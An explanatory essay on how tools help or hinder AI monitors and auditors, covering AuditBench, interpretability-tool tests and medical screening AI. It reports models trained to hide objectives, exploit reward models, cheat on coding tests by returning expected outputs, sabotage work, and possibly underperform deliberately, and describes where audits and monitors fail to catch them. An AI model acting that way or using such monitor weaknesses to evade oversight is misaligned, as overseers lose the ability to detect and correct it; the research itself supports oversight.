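A simpler experiment points to the reason. When models had to check sums of three-digit numbers, a 1-billion-parameter model became much less accurate as the sums grew longer, while a 3-billion-parameter model stayed steady. Letting the smaller model write and run code removed most of the difference. Kang and colleagues also prove that if a model has to learn which equations a + b = c are true for numbers below M, the amount it must memorize grows with M³. With an exact tool, it doesn't need to memorize any of them. Real models can learn a procedure for addition instead of a table of sums,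 so the bound overstates how hard the task is for them, but small models seem to apply such procedures unreliably.

An imperfect filter can still be useful. Suppose 20 of the 64 solutions are right, and the check rejects 10% of those and 70% of the wrong ones. About 18 right and 13 wrong solutions remain, so the share that are right rises from 31% to 58%. Losing two right solutions matters little when 18 are left. Wrong rejections matter more for a monitor that judges a single piece of work, because each one is a false alarm.

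The check worked best in algebra, number theory and counting. Accuracy fell in geometry and on the hardest problems. The gains were smaller on school-level arithmetic, where the verifiers already did well. The small models also struggled to verify solutions without training on examples from a larger model, GPT-4o-mini.

### Why an exact tool is not enough

Llama-3.2-3B failed with a calculator, yet T1 succeeded with an even smaller model from the same family and an equally exact tool. The difference is that T1 left less to the model. T1 ran the check on every solution, so the model never had to decide whether to use it. The calculations were already written in the solution, whereas Llama-3.2-3B had to work out what to calculate from a word problem. T1's models had also been trained to write the code. A failed check removed only one of 64 candidates, whereas a misused calculator replaced the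 model's only answer.

Exact output is useful mainly when the monitor can make the right query and the result settles the question. Search results are much less exact, but they improved judges' verdicts on long factual answers, where each claim gave the system something definite to look up. On programming tasks, Findeis and colleagues' system greatly improved judges' performance where they were doing badly and worsened it where they were nearly perfect, although it ran code in both cases. It can therefore be worth requiring a tool for one kind of case and withholding it for another.

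An overseer could also let a separate program decide when to call a tool. Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict, from a model's internal activity, whether it could answer a question well enough without a tool. The model used the tool only when the classifier predicted it needed help. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had never chosen to search on the description task, so this method raised its score from 0.70 to 0.79. But on word problems, the method gave the model the calculator more often and lowered its score from 0.51 to 0.43. The classifier could identify questions the model would get wrong, but not predict whether the calculator would help. Classifiers trained to predict directly whether a tool would help were less reliable, because that also depends on what the tool returns and how well the model uses it.

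## Auditing agents given inspection tools

An auditing agent is a language model that investigates another model for hidden or unwanted behaviour. It must decide what to look for as well as how to look, whereas a model that checks a sum or a program starts with a definite question. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how extra tools affect such an agent. Most of the tools helped little, and some made the agent clearly less successful.

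### How AuditBench works

The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each to show one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation. Others, such as giving nothing but positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, appear only in particular situations. None of the models readily reveals its behaviour when asked. The four models for each behaviour were trained in different ways and vary greatly in how hard they are to audit.

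The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can always chat with the target, including giving it instructions and holding long conversations. In each run, it investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, not counting tool output, and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A separate model checks whether any of the ten is right. The baseline set-up allows only chat, and 12 other set-ups each add one tool. Each set-up gets 16 runs on each target, for a total of 896 runs per set-up.

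| Tool | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Prefilling | The investigator writes the first words of the target's reply, and the target continues from them |
| User sampling | The target writes the user's next message instead of its own reply |
| Text completion | The target continues a piece of plain text, outside any chat |
| Petri summaries | Summaries of 50 conversations that Petri, another auditing agent, has already held with the target |
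| Steering | Software shifts the target's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) in a chosen direction, and returns the altered reply beside the normal one |
| Sparse autoencoder | A program splits activations into separate features, each with a short label for the concept it seems to represent |
| Logit lens | A program converts activations from partway through the target into the words they already point to |
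| Activation oracle | A language model describes the target's activations in plain English |
| Scaffolded tools | A second model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs for prefilling, user sampling or text completion, runs the target on all of them and returns the results |

Steering comes in two versions, one that pushes the target towards honesty and one that pushes it towards the internal state it has at the start of a confession. Scaffolding comes in three versions, one for each of the first three tools.

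All 56 targets have a planted behaviour, and an investigator that guesses wrong nine times still succeeds if its tenth guess is right. The success rate therefore measures how often the investigator finds the planted behaviour, not how often it would accuse a harmless model. A tool that produces false accusations lowers the score only if it keeps the investigator from finding the real behaviour.

### Most tools did not help

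| Set-up | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

Honesty steering cut the number of successful runs from about 318 to about 200, far more than chance could explain. The drop with Petri's summaries was smaller, and barely statistically significant if the runs were independent.

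On the easiest group of targets, the five tools that read or alter activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on another group and lowered the rate by 3.5 and 3.8 points on the remaining two. On the hardest group, nine of the 12 tools scored below chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

Nine out of 12 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all 12 comparisons share one baseline. Each set-up had 224 runs on the hardest group, where success rates averaged 22%, so chance could easily move a result by five percentage points either way. If the baseline scored high by chance, that alone might have put most of the tools below it. There is firmer evidence that no tool helped much on the targets where the investigator most needed help.

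The gains from scaffolding were also uneven. Half the targets had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from example conversations. Scaffolded text completion found 87% and 83% of the behaviours in the two groups trained on documents, but an average of about 31% in the two trained on conversations. This makes sense, because a model that learned from documents may reveal their contents when it continues plain text. An overseer who didn't know how a behaviour had arisen couldn't count on such a large gain.

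Some researchers had expected more from interpretability tools, which aim to show what happens inside a model. In an online discussion of *AuditBench*, one commenter called the results a "meaningful negative update" on using such tools for audits. Another agreed but argued that the results are evidence mostly against the best current methods, and less against the general approach, much of which remains unexplored.

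A fault in the training data caused half the targets to sometimes write the user's lines as well as their own, which could have distorted the original experiments. The researchers corrected the data, retrained those models and reran every experiment. The figures above come from the reruns.

### Tools left unused

The researchers also tested the tools without an investigator. In one test, they gave a tool's output to Haiku in a single prompt and asked for ten guesses. In another, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 the true behaviour and asked it to judge which pieces of output were strong evidence for it. Some tools did well in these tests but didn't improve the investigator's performance, and Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. The second test overstates how useful the tools are, since recognizing evidence for a known answer is much easier than finding the answer. The first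 is fairer, although the tools' inputs were not the same as in the full investigations.

The gap arose partly because investigators used the tools poorly. Investigators with text completion never called it in two thirds of runs. On behaviours that the scaffolded version found reliably, those with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs. Investigators with prefilling often made the target begin with words it would probably have used anyway, which reveals nothing new. The researchers' earlier AuditBench blog post adds that agents often called even a productive tool only five to ten times before returning to ordinary chat.

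Claude Haiku 4.5 also wrote the inputs for the scaffolded tools. It could therefore write useful inputs when a program prompted it for 100 of them, but it seldom did so when it was running the investigation. Its weakness here was in operating the tool, and scaffolding removed that part of the job, much as T1 did by running its code check on every solution.

Part of the gain may come from having more evidence. One call to a scaffolded tool could return 100 replies, none of which counted towards the investigator's 25,000 tokens. The comparison doesn't separate this advantage from the benefit of better or more varied inputs.

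### False leads

Tools also drew investigators away from work that would have succeeded. Petri's summaries show this displacement most clearly, because they helped with one behaviour about as much as they hurt with another:

| Behaviour | Found with chat alone | Found with Petri summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Withholding information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

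Investigators that read the summaries probed the target about a third as often as those with chat alone. Half of them used these probes to test ideas from Petri, such as that the target wanted to preserve itself, which investigators without the summaries almost never considered. Haiku skipped checks that would have revealed the answer, whereas the fact-checkers studied by Agarwal and colleagues lost little by doing less work.

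The summaries matched the task poorly because Petri had used its default scenarios. Many of these give the target an opportunity for serious sabotage, but few of the 14 behaviours involve anything similar. Summaries of better-chosen conversations might have helped overall. AuditBench didn't test giving investigators the summaries only after they had probed the target themselves, but this might also help, since Kunar's students did better when they searched an image before seeing the marks.

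Honesty steering misled investigators because the steered targets often admitted to misconduct they hadn't engaged in, and investigators followed up these false confessions. On the easiest group of targets, steering lowered the success rate by 11 points, compared with 5 for Petri's summaries.

The investigator also couldn't avoid honesty steering, because the steering tool replaced the ordinary chat function and every message to the target brought back a steered reply as well as a normal one. Good's proof assumes that a judge can ignore what it learns, but the investigator had to read the misleading reply before it could discount it. The second kind of steering worked the same way and was still one of the two best tools that used activations, so the extra reading alone can't explain the harm. The false confessions probably account for most of it.

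### Evidence without the right hypothesis

Investigators sometimes had the evidence and still reached the wrong conclusion. One set of targets cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. For these targets, the sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the hidden behaviour. But the investigators asked general questions about puzzles and coding and didn't check for this kind of cheating.

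The same thing happened with evidence in plain English. Another set of targets grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but investigators mistook it for flattery.

A more capable judge might have made the connection in both cases. Choosing inputs better would not have been enough, because the tools had already returned the useful evidence. Scaffolding can therefore help an investigator that seldom calls a tool, but is less likely to help one that misreads the results.

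### Behaviours that a tool revealed

Some tools produced large gains on individual behaviours that average success rates don't show. One set of targets argued against proposed AI regulations when a user brought up specific legislation. On the version in the easiest group, investigators using chat alone found this behaviour in one run out of 16. With the sparse autoencoder, they saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and found the behaviour in eight runs. They did better with the activation oracle, which led to success in 14 runs, and with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion, which led to success in 15 each.

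Scaffolded user sampling helped investigators identify the targets that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When these targets had to write a user's message, they often invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This gave investigators the idea of comparing how the target treated people from different AI companies. With this tool, they found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the target and 14 of 16 on another. They rarely found it with chat alone, and none of the tools that used activations helped.

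In both cases the investigator got a topic from the tool and then confirmed the behaviour through ordinary chat. A false lead can do harm because it also directs the questions that follow.

### Behaviours nobody planted

Results with planted behaviours may not apply to other models. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that how well interpretability tools work on models with planted behaviours depends strongly on how those models were trained. The behaviours may also be weaker than intended. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) compared 13 AuditBench models with ordinary Qwen3-14B, and only seven met its preregistered standard for clearly showing their stated behaviour. But the main AuditBench results come from the Llama versions, all of which showed their behaviours more strongly than ordinary Llama in the benchmark's own tests.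 A weak behaviour would also be hard to find with any tool, so it wouldn't easily explain why some tools did worse than chat alone.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by studying behaviours that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and looks for unexpected replies. An AI agent then edits the prompt in different ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

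For example, the open model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function named randomNum, with parameters max and min. Gemma said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 replies, but in only one of 30 after the agent renamed the parameters a and b, so the original names had caused the mistake.

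The researchers used such experiments to test interpretability tools. A predictor model read a conversation and a claim that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. Claims counted as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as false if it had changed it by 15 or less. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to a tool that read the target's activations.

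One of these tools was a natural-language autoencoder, which consists of two language models. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. The other two tools were an activation oracle and a sparse autoencoder.

The table gives results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each score is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

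| Predictor | Conversation alone | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini significantly worse. The tools also didn't help Opus with a second target, Qwen3-8B. Changing the number of tool calls made no difference, nor did having Claude Fable 5 optimize the prompts and settings overnight. The result is more convincing because several of the researchers had helped develop the tools they were testing.

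### Why the tools did not improve predictions

The predictors used the tools and often changed their answers as a result, but the output seldom contained the information they needed. It usually included both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues examined the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for 479 true claims and found such a statement for only three.

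Weaker clues were more common. At least one description supported the proposed cause for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. But most of this information was already visible in the conversation, and adding it to the predictor's own estimate raised the score by only 0.001.

The tools also made predictors more likely to say that an edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. The tool made Opus less ready to predict an effect but barely changed how well it could tell true claims from false ones. If predicting an effect counts as flagging a case, d′ fell only from 1.26 to 1.21, while the decision threshold rose from 0.02 to 0.27. On a set where only a fifth of the claims were true, the same shift would have made the tool look useful by raising accuracy from about 74% to 77%.

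One case shows how the autoencoder's descriptions could mislead the predictor. Gemma had to look up the goals of streamers on the video site Twitch, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma entered "xqc", a famous streamer's name that was also the default value for a different tool in the prompt. Changing that default stopped Gemma from choosing the name, so Gemma had evidently copied it from there. Without the descriptions, the predictor noticed that the name appeared only as the default, and it put the probability that changing it would matter at 56%. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and the predictor lowered its estimate to 32% when it was given them.

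In another case, Gemma wrongly said that a piece of code was meant to prevent compiler optimization. The predictor first thought that the surrounding code had caused the mistake. But the descriptions kept mentioning compiler optimization and nothing about the surrounding code, which suggested that Gemma was repeating a memorized association. The predictor correctly raised its probability that the mistake would persist without the surrounding code. Across all the claims, helpful cases like this one and misleading ones roughly cancelled out.

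This differs from the under-use in AuditBench. On short conversations, the researchers gave the predictor every description at once, so it did not have to select any, and it still did no better. A scaffold that only fetched more output would probably not have helped.

The test has important limits. Anyone who can run the target can make the edit and see what happens, so they don't need a tool to predict the result. Interpretability tools are most useful where such a check is impossible, for example when an overseer wants to know whether a model privately suspected it was being tested. Most of the behaviours were simple mistakes, and deliberate deception might leave clearer traces in a model's activations. The researchers allowed tools only to read activations, because altering them would have come close to running the experiment. Some effects may be impossible to predict, so nobody knows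 how much room there was for improvement.

In a separate account of the work, Karvonen and colleagues apply these results to the safety reports that Anthropic publishes with its models. The reports often use readings of a model's activations to support claims about what it believed. For instance, a report might say that a model thought it was allowed to bypass a permission check. That is reassuring only if the belief caused the bypass, so that the model would otherwise have respected the check. The researchers think such claims should count only as suggestive evidence until the tools do better on tests like theirs. They also note that most of the case studies in these reports don't compare the tool's findings with what a reader could learn from the conversation alone.

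### Would a stronger investigator close the gap?

Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap "may narrow as agents become more capable", but their published results use only Haiku 4.5 as the investigator. A stronger model might call useful tools more often, recognize false confessions and connect a feature about programming contests with cheating on tests. These are all things the investigator failed to do, so it is reasonable to expect progress on them.

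CHIVE suggests that this progress has a limit, because no investigator can extract information that a tool doesn't provide. Its predictors were far more capable than Haiku, but none gained from the tools. Greater ability also didn't reliably protect against harm. Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted almost as well as Opus 4.8 from the conversation alone, but the natural-language autoencoder lowered Gemini's score by 0.139 and Opus's by 0.006. A model's accuracy without a tool is therefore a poor guide to how the tool will affect it.

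Access to a real codebase also made a more recent auditor elicit less cheating. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) ran Petri with GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as auditors. The auditors invented coding tasks to see whether a target would cheat on them, and a panel of judge models scored the cheating from 1 to 10. When Grok could draw on a real codebase for ideas, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 with one target and from 3.9 to 1.8 with the other. GPT-5.6 Sol found almost no cheating with or without the codebase, so its results were too low to tell whether the codebase reduced them.

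When the auditors instead received records of how the target had behaved on a related benchmark, scores rose in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. But a prompt containing only the benchmark's abstract produced most of the same rise, probably because the abstract described a good way to provoke cheating. Neither the records nor the abstract consistently affected scores on the other two behaviours tested, and the benefit from the records disappeared when the researchers described cheating differently.

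A lower score doesn't necessarily mean a worse audit. In the two pairings where the codebase reduced cheating, it also made the invented tasks more realistic. If a target cheats less when a task looks real, the lower score may be a better estimate of how it behaves in ordinary use. Anthropic reports that giving auditing agents real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases made their tests much more realistic. A judge model picked the audit over a real coding session 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. An auditor trying to find any case of cheating might therefore need different tools from one trying to estimate how common cheating is.

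*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, still describes large gains for agents from interpretability tools as an open challenge.

### Audits that succeeded with tools

People have used some of the same tools effectively. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which four teams of researchers investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The experimenters had taught Claude that reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, have 52 odd preferences, such as chocolate in every recipe. They trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited preferences outside those 47, which showed that it had learned to do whatever it believed would earn a high score. They also trained it to hide this goal.

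Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. On the fastest team, one researcher found it in 90 minutes, using a sparse autoencoder to look for features that were active when the model read about an AI with concerning behaviours. These features led the researcher to the training documents about reward models. The fourth team, the only one without access to the training data, failed.

An ordinary search of the training data for similar text uncovered the model's secret as well as the autoencoder did when given the same phrase. The autoencoder was more useful for the harder question of why the model had put chocolate in an omelette. A search for text like the recipe would find only more recipes, but the features active while the model wrote it included some about the preferences of reward models. With only four teams, the exercise can't show how much the autoencoder helped on average.

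Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a later test in which an AI auditor examined a similar target without access to the training data. The auditor found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time with natural-language autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. It still failed in most runs, but the improvement was large for a kind of tool that gave no benefit in CHIVE.

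The difference probably comes from where the cause is. A planted motive can appear in a model's activations as a theme unrelated to the conversation, so an auditor can look for anything that seems out of place. In Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, an oracle recovered a secret word that a model had learned to hint at but never say. The causes in CHIVE were parts of the prompt, so they didn't stand out, and the predictor had to work out which of many visible details mattered.

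The tool's descriptions can also be false. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a rabbit, one description quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that descriptions usually get the general theme right even when the details are wrong, and that claims repeated across neighbouring words are more likely to be true. They therefore look for repeated themes and check them by other methods. An auditing agent that treated each description as fact would not be protected against false details.

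Some of the tool's published successes may also have been possible without it. Karvonen and colleagues took four behaviours that the tool had helped to explain, described them to two older Claude models, and asked for five possible causes of each. For every behaviour, both models included the published cause among their first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. Listing the right cause is easier than confirming it, but the result suggests that part of the tool's value lay in supporting ideas an investigator could have had without it.

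The fullest test of a person and an auditing agent together is in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), which used three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two benign models. Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly. Unlike AuditBench, this test included benign models, so it could also have revealed false alarms.

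The agent's own report and average scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations had almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence was lost when the agent combined thousands of conversations into one report. The averages hid the difference because even the benign models behaved oddly quite often. The agent had again failed to draw the right conclusion from the evidence its tool found, but this time the researcher identified the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning behaviour.

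Shorter accounts of an agent's work can lose useful detail in other audits too. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), models audited benchmark questions for faults. On one benchmark, the auditors found useful clues in the full programs that agents had written while attempting the questions. On another, the auditors saw only summaries of the agents' work, which helped some auditors modestly and made others no better or slightly worse.

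The sabotage test had no round in which the researcher worked without Petri, so it doesn't measure how much the agent helped him. The saboteurs also made little effort to hide, and some wrote down their intention to cause harm. A model that deliberately worked slightly below its ability would be much harder to catch, because each poor result might look like an honest mistake. An auditor would have to compare its average performance across many tasks, and Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their current agents do this effectively with the tools they have.

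## Testing a monitor with and without a tool

An overseer has to test a monitor and a tool together, because neither one's accuracy is enough to predict how well the combination will do. Without such tests, poor tools can stay in use for a long time. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of the cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, which made the overall pattern hard to notice.

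### How many judgements a test needs

The basic test has the same monitor judge the same cases with the tool and without it, on the same budget of time or computing. Suppose an overseer worries that a detector lowers reviewers' accuracy from 75% to 70%, and compares two separate groups of reviewers. For an 80% chance of detecting such a fall at the usual 5% significance level, each group has to make about 1,250 judgements:

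n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Smaller effects need far larger tests. To detect a fall from 75% to 72.5%, each group would need about 4,900 judgements.

Even these numbers are enough only if every judgement is independent, but a careless reviewer tends to get many cases wrong. If each reviewer judges 50 cases and the correlation between one reviewer's judgements is 0.05, the test needs about 4,300 judgements per group, or 86 reviewers.

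Having the same reviewers judge each case with and without the tool usually requires fewer cases, because only the verdicts that change affect the measured difference in accuracy. If the tool corrects 5% of verdicts and spoils 10%, about 470 cases judged twice are enough to detect the same five-point fall. The reviewers must forget the cases between sessions, and half of them should start with the tool so that practice doesn't favour either condition. A language model can judge a case twice without remembering it, but running it ten times on each case mainly measures how much its answers vary and doesn't replace a larger set of cases.

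The overseer should also report results separately for cases where the tool was right and where it was wrong, because large opposite effects can average out to a small one. This takes more data than the main comparison. If the tool is right 88% of the time, only 150 of a group's 1,250 judgements concern its mistakes. That is enough to detect a fall in accuracy of about 15 points, but not one of five. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers judged 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cases the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The researchers could measure this with so few readers because they deliberately included many AI errors.

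Separate results for right and wrong advice also let an overseer predict how accuracy would change with a better or worse tool. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the AI's advice was right 75% of the time by design, so accuracy was 0.75x + 0.25y, where x is the share of right advice that people followed and y is the share of wrong advice that they overrode. The different ways of presenting the advice changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told right advice from wrong. If a new display raised x by 10 points and lowered y by 20, accuracy would rise by 2.5 points with this AI but fall by 2 points with an AI that was right 60% of the time.

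Results by skill are also worth reporting if the overseer measures skill on separate cases. Otherwise, luck in the baseline could look like a benefit. The overseer then needs to repeat the whole test after the monitors have had some practice, because the raters Jain and colleagues studied lost accuracy with a display that had not significantly affected their accuracy earlier.

### Why a test set changes the readers

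Bad cases are rare in ordinary use. If 2% of cases are bad, 1,250 judgements include only about 25 bad ones. Researchers therefore add more bad cases, measure the hit rate and false-alarm rate, and use those rates to calculate accuracy at a realistic base rate. This works only if both rates stay the same when bad cases are common.

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) found that breast radiologists did not. The study used 758 mammograms from Swedish screening, half from women who turned out to have cancer. Three radiologists shared the reading, first without AI and six weeks later with it.

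| Who read the 758 mammograms | Cancers recalled | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening radiologists | 61% | 98% |
| Test radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Test radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |

Nobody told the test radiologists how many of the women had cancer, but they probably noticed that cancers were common and became quicker to recall women. The high share of cancers may not explain the whole difference, because the original readers also knew about symptoms and earlier biopsies.

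The AI improved accuracy on this set from 74% to 80%, although the radiologists found 23 fewer cancers with it. An earlier study had set the AI's threshold to match the specificity of the average radiologist in ordinary screening, and the AI's verdicts moved the readers' specificity back towards that level. Readers in real screening already clear 98% of healthy women, so almost none of this improvement would be possible there. Reading time also differed between the two conditions, averaging 13 seconds per mammogram with the AI and 21 without it, so the readers may have missed some cancers with the AI simply because they looked more briefly.

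An overseer can avoid this problem by planting a few bad cases in ordinary work, as Anthropic did when it inserted one dangerous command into each tester's coding session. This yields very little data per monitor, so the test needs many monitors or a long time.

### Recording the monitor's own answer first

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes a three-step design that many researchers use to find out why a tool helped or hurt, since accuracy alone doesn't show this. A person answers, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. Researchers compare the two answers to see what effect the advice had.

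A shared error is easy to mistake for over-reliance without the monitor's first answer. *From Text to Trust* (2025) counts people as over-relying whenever their decision matches a wrong AI decision. In the earlier example of overlapping errors, the tool is wrong in 40% of cases and the monitor alone makes the same mistake in half of those, so this measure would put the monitor's over-reliance at 50% even if it never looked at the tool. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks only at cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, and counts how often they switched. Its measure of over-reliance is the w in the condition for harm, the chance of switching to a wrong verdict, and its measure of under-reliance is 1 − c.

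*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) compares these measures with a third, the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves towards the AI's answer on a continuous scale. It also notes that some researchers measure only whether people with AI do better than people alone. An overseer deciding whether to install a tool needs this comparison, and the switching rates help explain its result.

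Asking people for an answer first also makes them look at the case before the tool can influence them, so the result may not apply to a product that shows its verdict immediately. A thorough experiment would have four groups: one that answers once without the tool, one that sees the verdict immediately, one that answers before and after seeing it, and one that answers twice without the tool. The last group is needed because people may improve on a second look, whatever the tool's verdict.

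### How cancer-marking software spread

Computer-aided detection, the cancer-marking software described earlier, spread through breast screening before anyone had tested it in use. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, increased its payments for it in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

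Early tests looked promising. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 cancers that screening had missed. With the software, their hit rate rose by ten percentage points, but their false-alarm rate rose by seven. Other early studies had radiologists record a reading and then look again with the software's marks. Readers who know that marks are coming may search less carefully the first time, which would lower the baseline and make the software look better.

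Two large studies later examined ordinary practice in the United States. The first covered 43 facilities and 429,345 mammograms between 1998 and 2002, and followed seven facilities that adopted the software. The second compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with the software to 129,807 read without it between 2003 and 2009. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the two rates.

| Study | Hit rate, without → with | False-alarm rate, without → with | d′, without → with |
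|---|---|---|---|
| Early test, 19 radiologists | 32.2% → 42.1% | 16.9% → 23.9% | 0.50 → 0.51 |
| Seven facilities, before and after adoption | 80.4% → 84.0% | 9.8% → 12.8% | 2.15 → 2.13 |
| 271 radiologists in ordinary practice | 87.3% → 85.3% | 8.6% → 8.4% | 2.51 → 2.43 |

The software did not make radiologists noticeably better at telling cancer from healthy tissue in any of the three. In the first two, it mainly made them more willing to recall women. Because nearly everyone in ordinary screening is healthy, that shift lowered accuracy at the seven facilities by about three points, though it would look like an improvement in a test that emphasizes the cancers found. Biopsies rose by about 20%, and the change in hit rate could be due to chance. A separate analysis of all 43 facilities, which adjusted for differences among patients and among radiologists, found significantly worse discrimination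 where radiologists used the software.

The second study found no improvement on any measure. Among 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software, the hit rate was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Neither study came closer to comparing the same monitors with and without the tool, but the cases were different, and radiologists may have used the software more on difficult mammograms. By then the software cost the American health system more than $400 million a year. In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, Fenton urged Congress to stop paying for it and argued that broad spending on any new medical technology should wait until large studies have shown that it works in practice.

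### The Swedish screening trial

Researchers in Sweden tested a newer AI system, along with the screening procedure built around it, before the system became routine there. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, they randomly assigned 105,934 women in 2021 and 2022 to AI-supported screening or to the Swedish standard, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

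In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a new arrangement in which an AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were about a tenth of the total. The radiologists saw the score from the start, but they read the images before they saw any of the AI's marks. Marks were available only for scores of 8 to 10, because the researchers worried that more marks would distract the radiologists or cause false alarms. The radiologists were also instructed to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously a false positive.

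The researchers stopped to check safety after enrolling 80,000 women, and followed participants for two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and either before the next round or within two years.

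| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group found more cancers without raising more false alarms, and it needed 44% fewer readings. This is strong evidence in favour of the arrangement.

The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports fewer missed cancers, and there were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial narrowly ruled out a larger increase than that.

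The rise in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Standard reading might have found some of the extra cancers at the next round, in which case the AI's benefit was finding them earlier. Others might never have caused harm. The trial didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis, so it can't show how many cancers were in each group.

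### What made the difference

The AI in MASAI detected cancer far better than the older software, and it was also used differently. In the American studies, facilities mostly added the software's marks to their radiologists' usual reading. The old software put up to four marks on an average mammogram, and produced nearly 2,000 false marks for each one that marked a cancer. MASAI showed marks on only about 30% of examinations, and used the AI's score to decide which women got a second reader. This resembles routing by confidence, except that a person still read every mammogram.

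MASAI can't separate the effects of these parts. It also didn't compare the same monitor with and without a tool, since most women in one group had one reader and all the women in the other had two. The marks might have had no effect, or even done some harm that the sorting outweighed. A third group with the sorting but no marks could have shown whether the marks helped.

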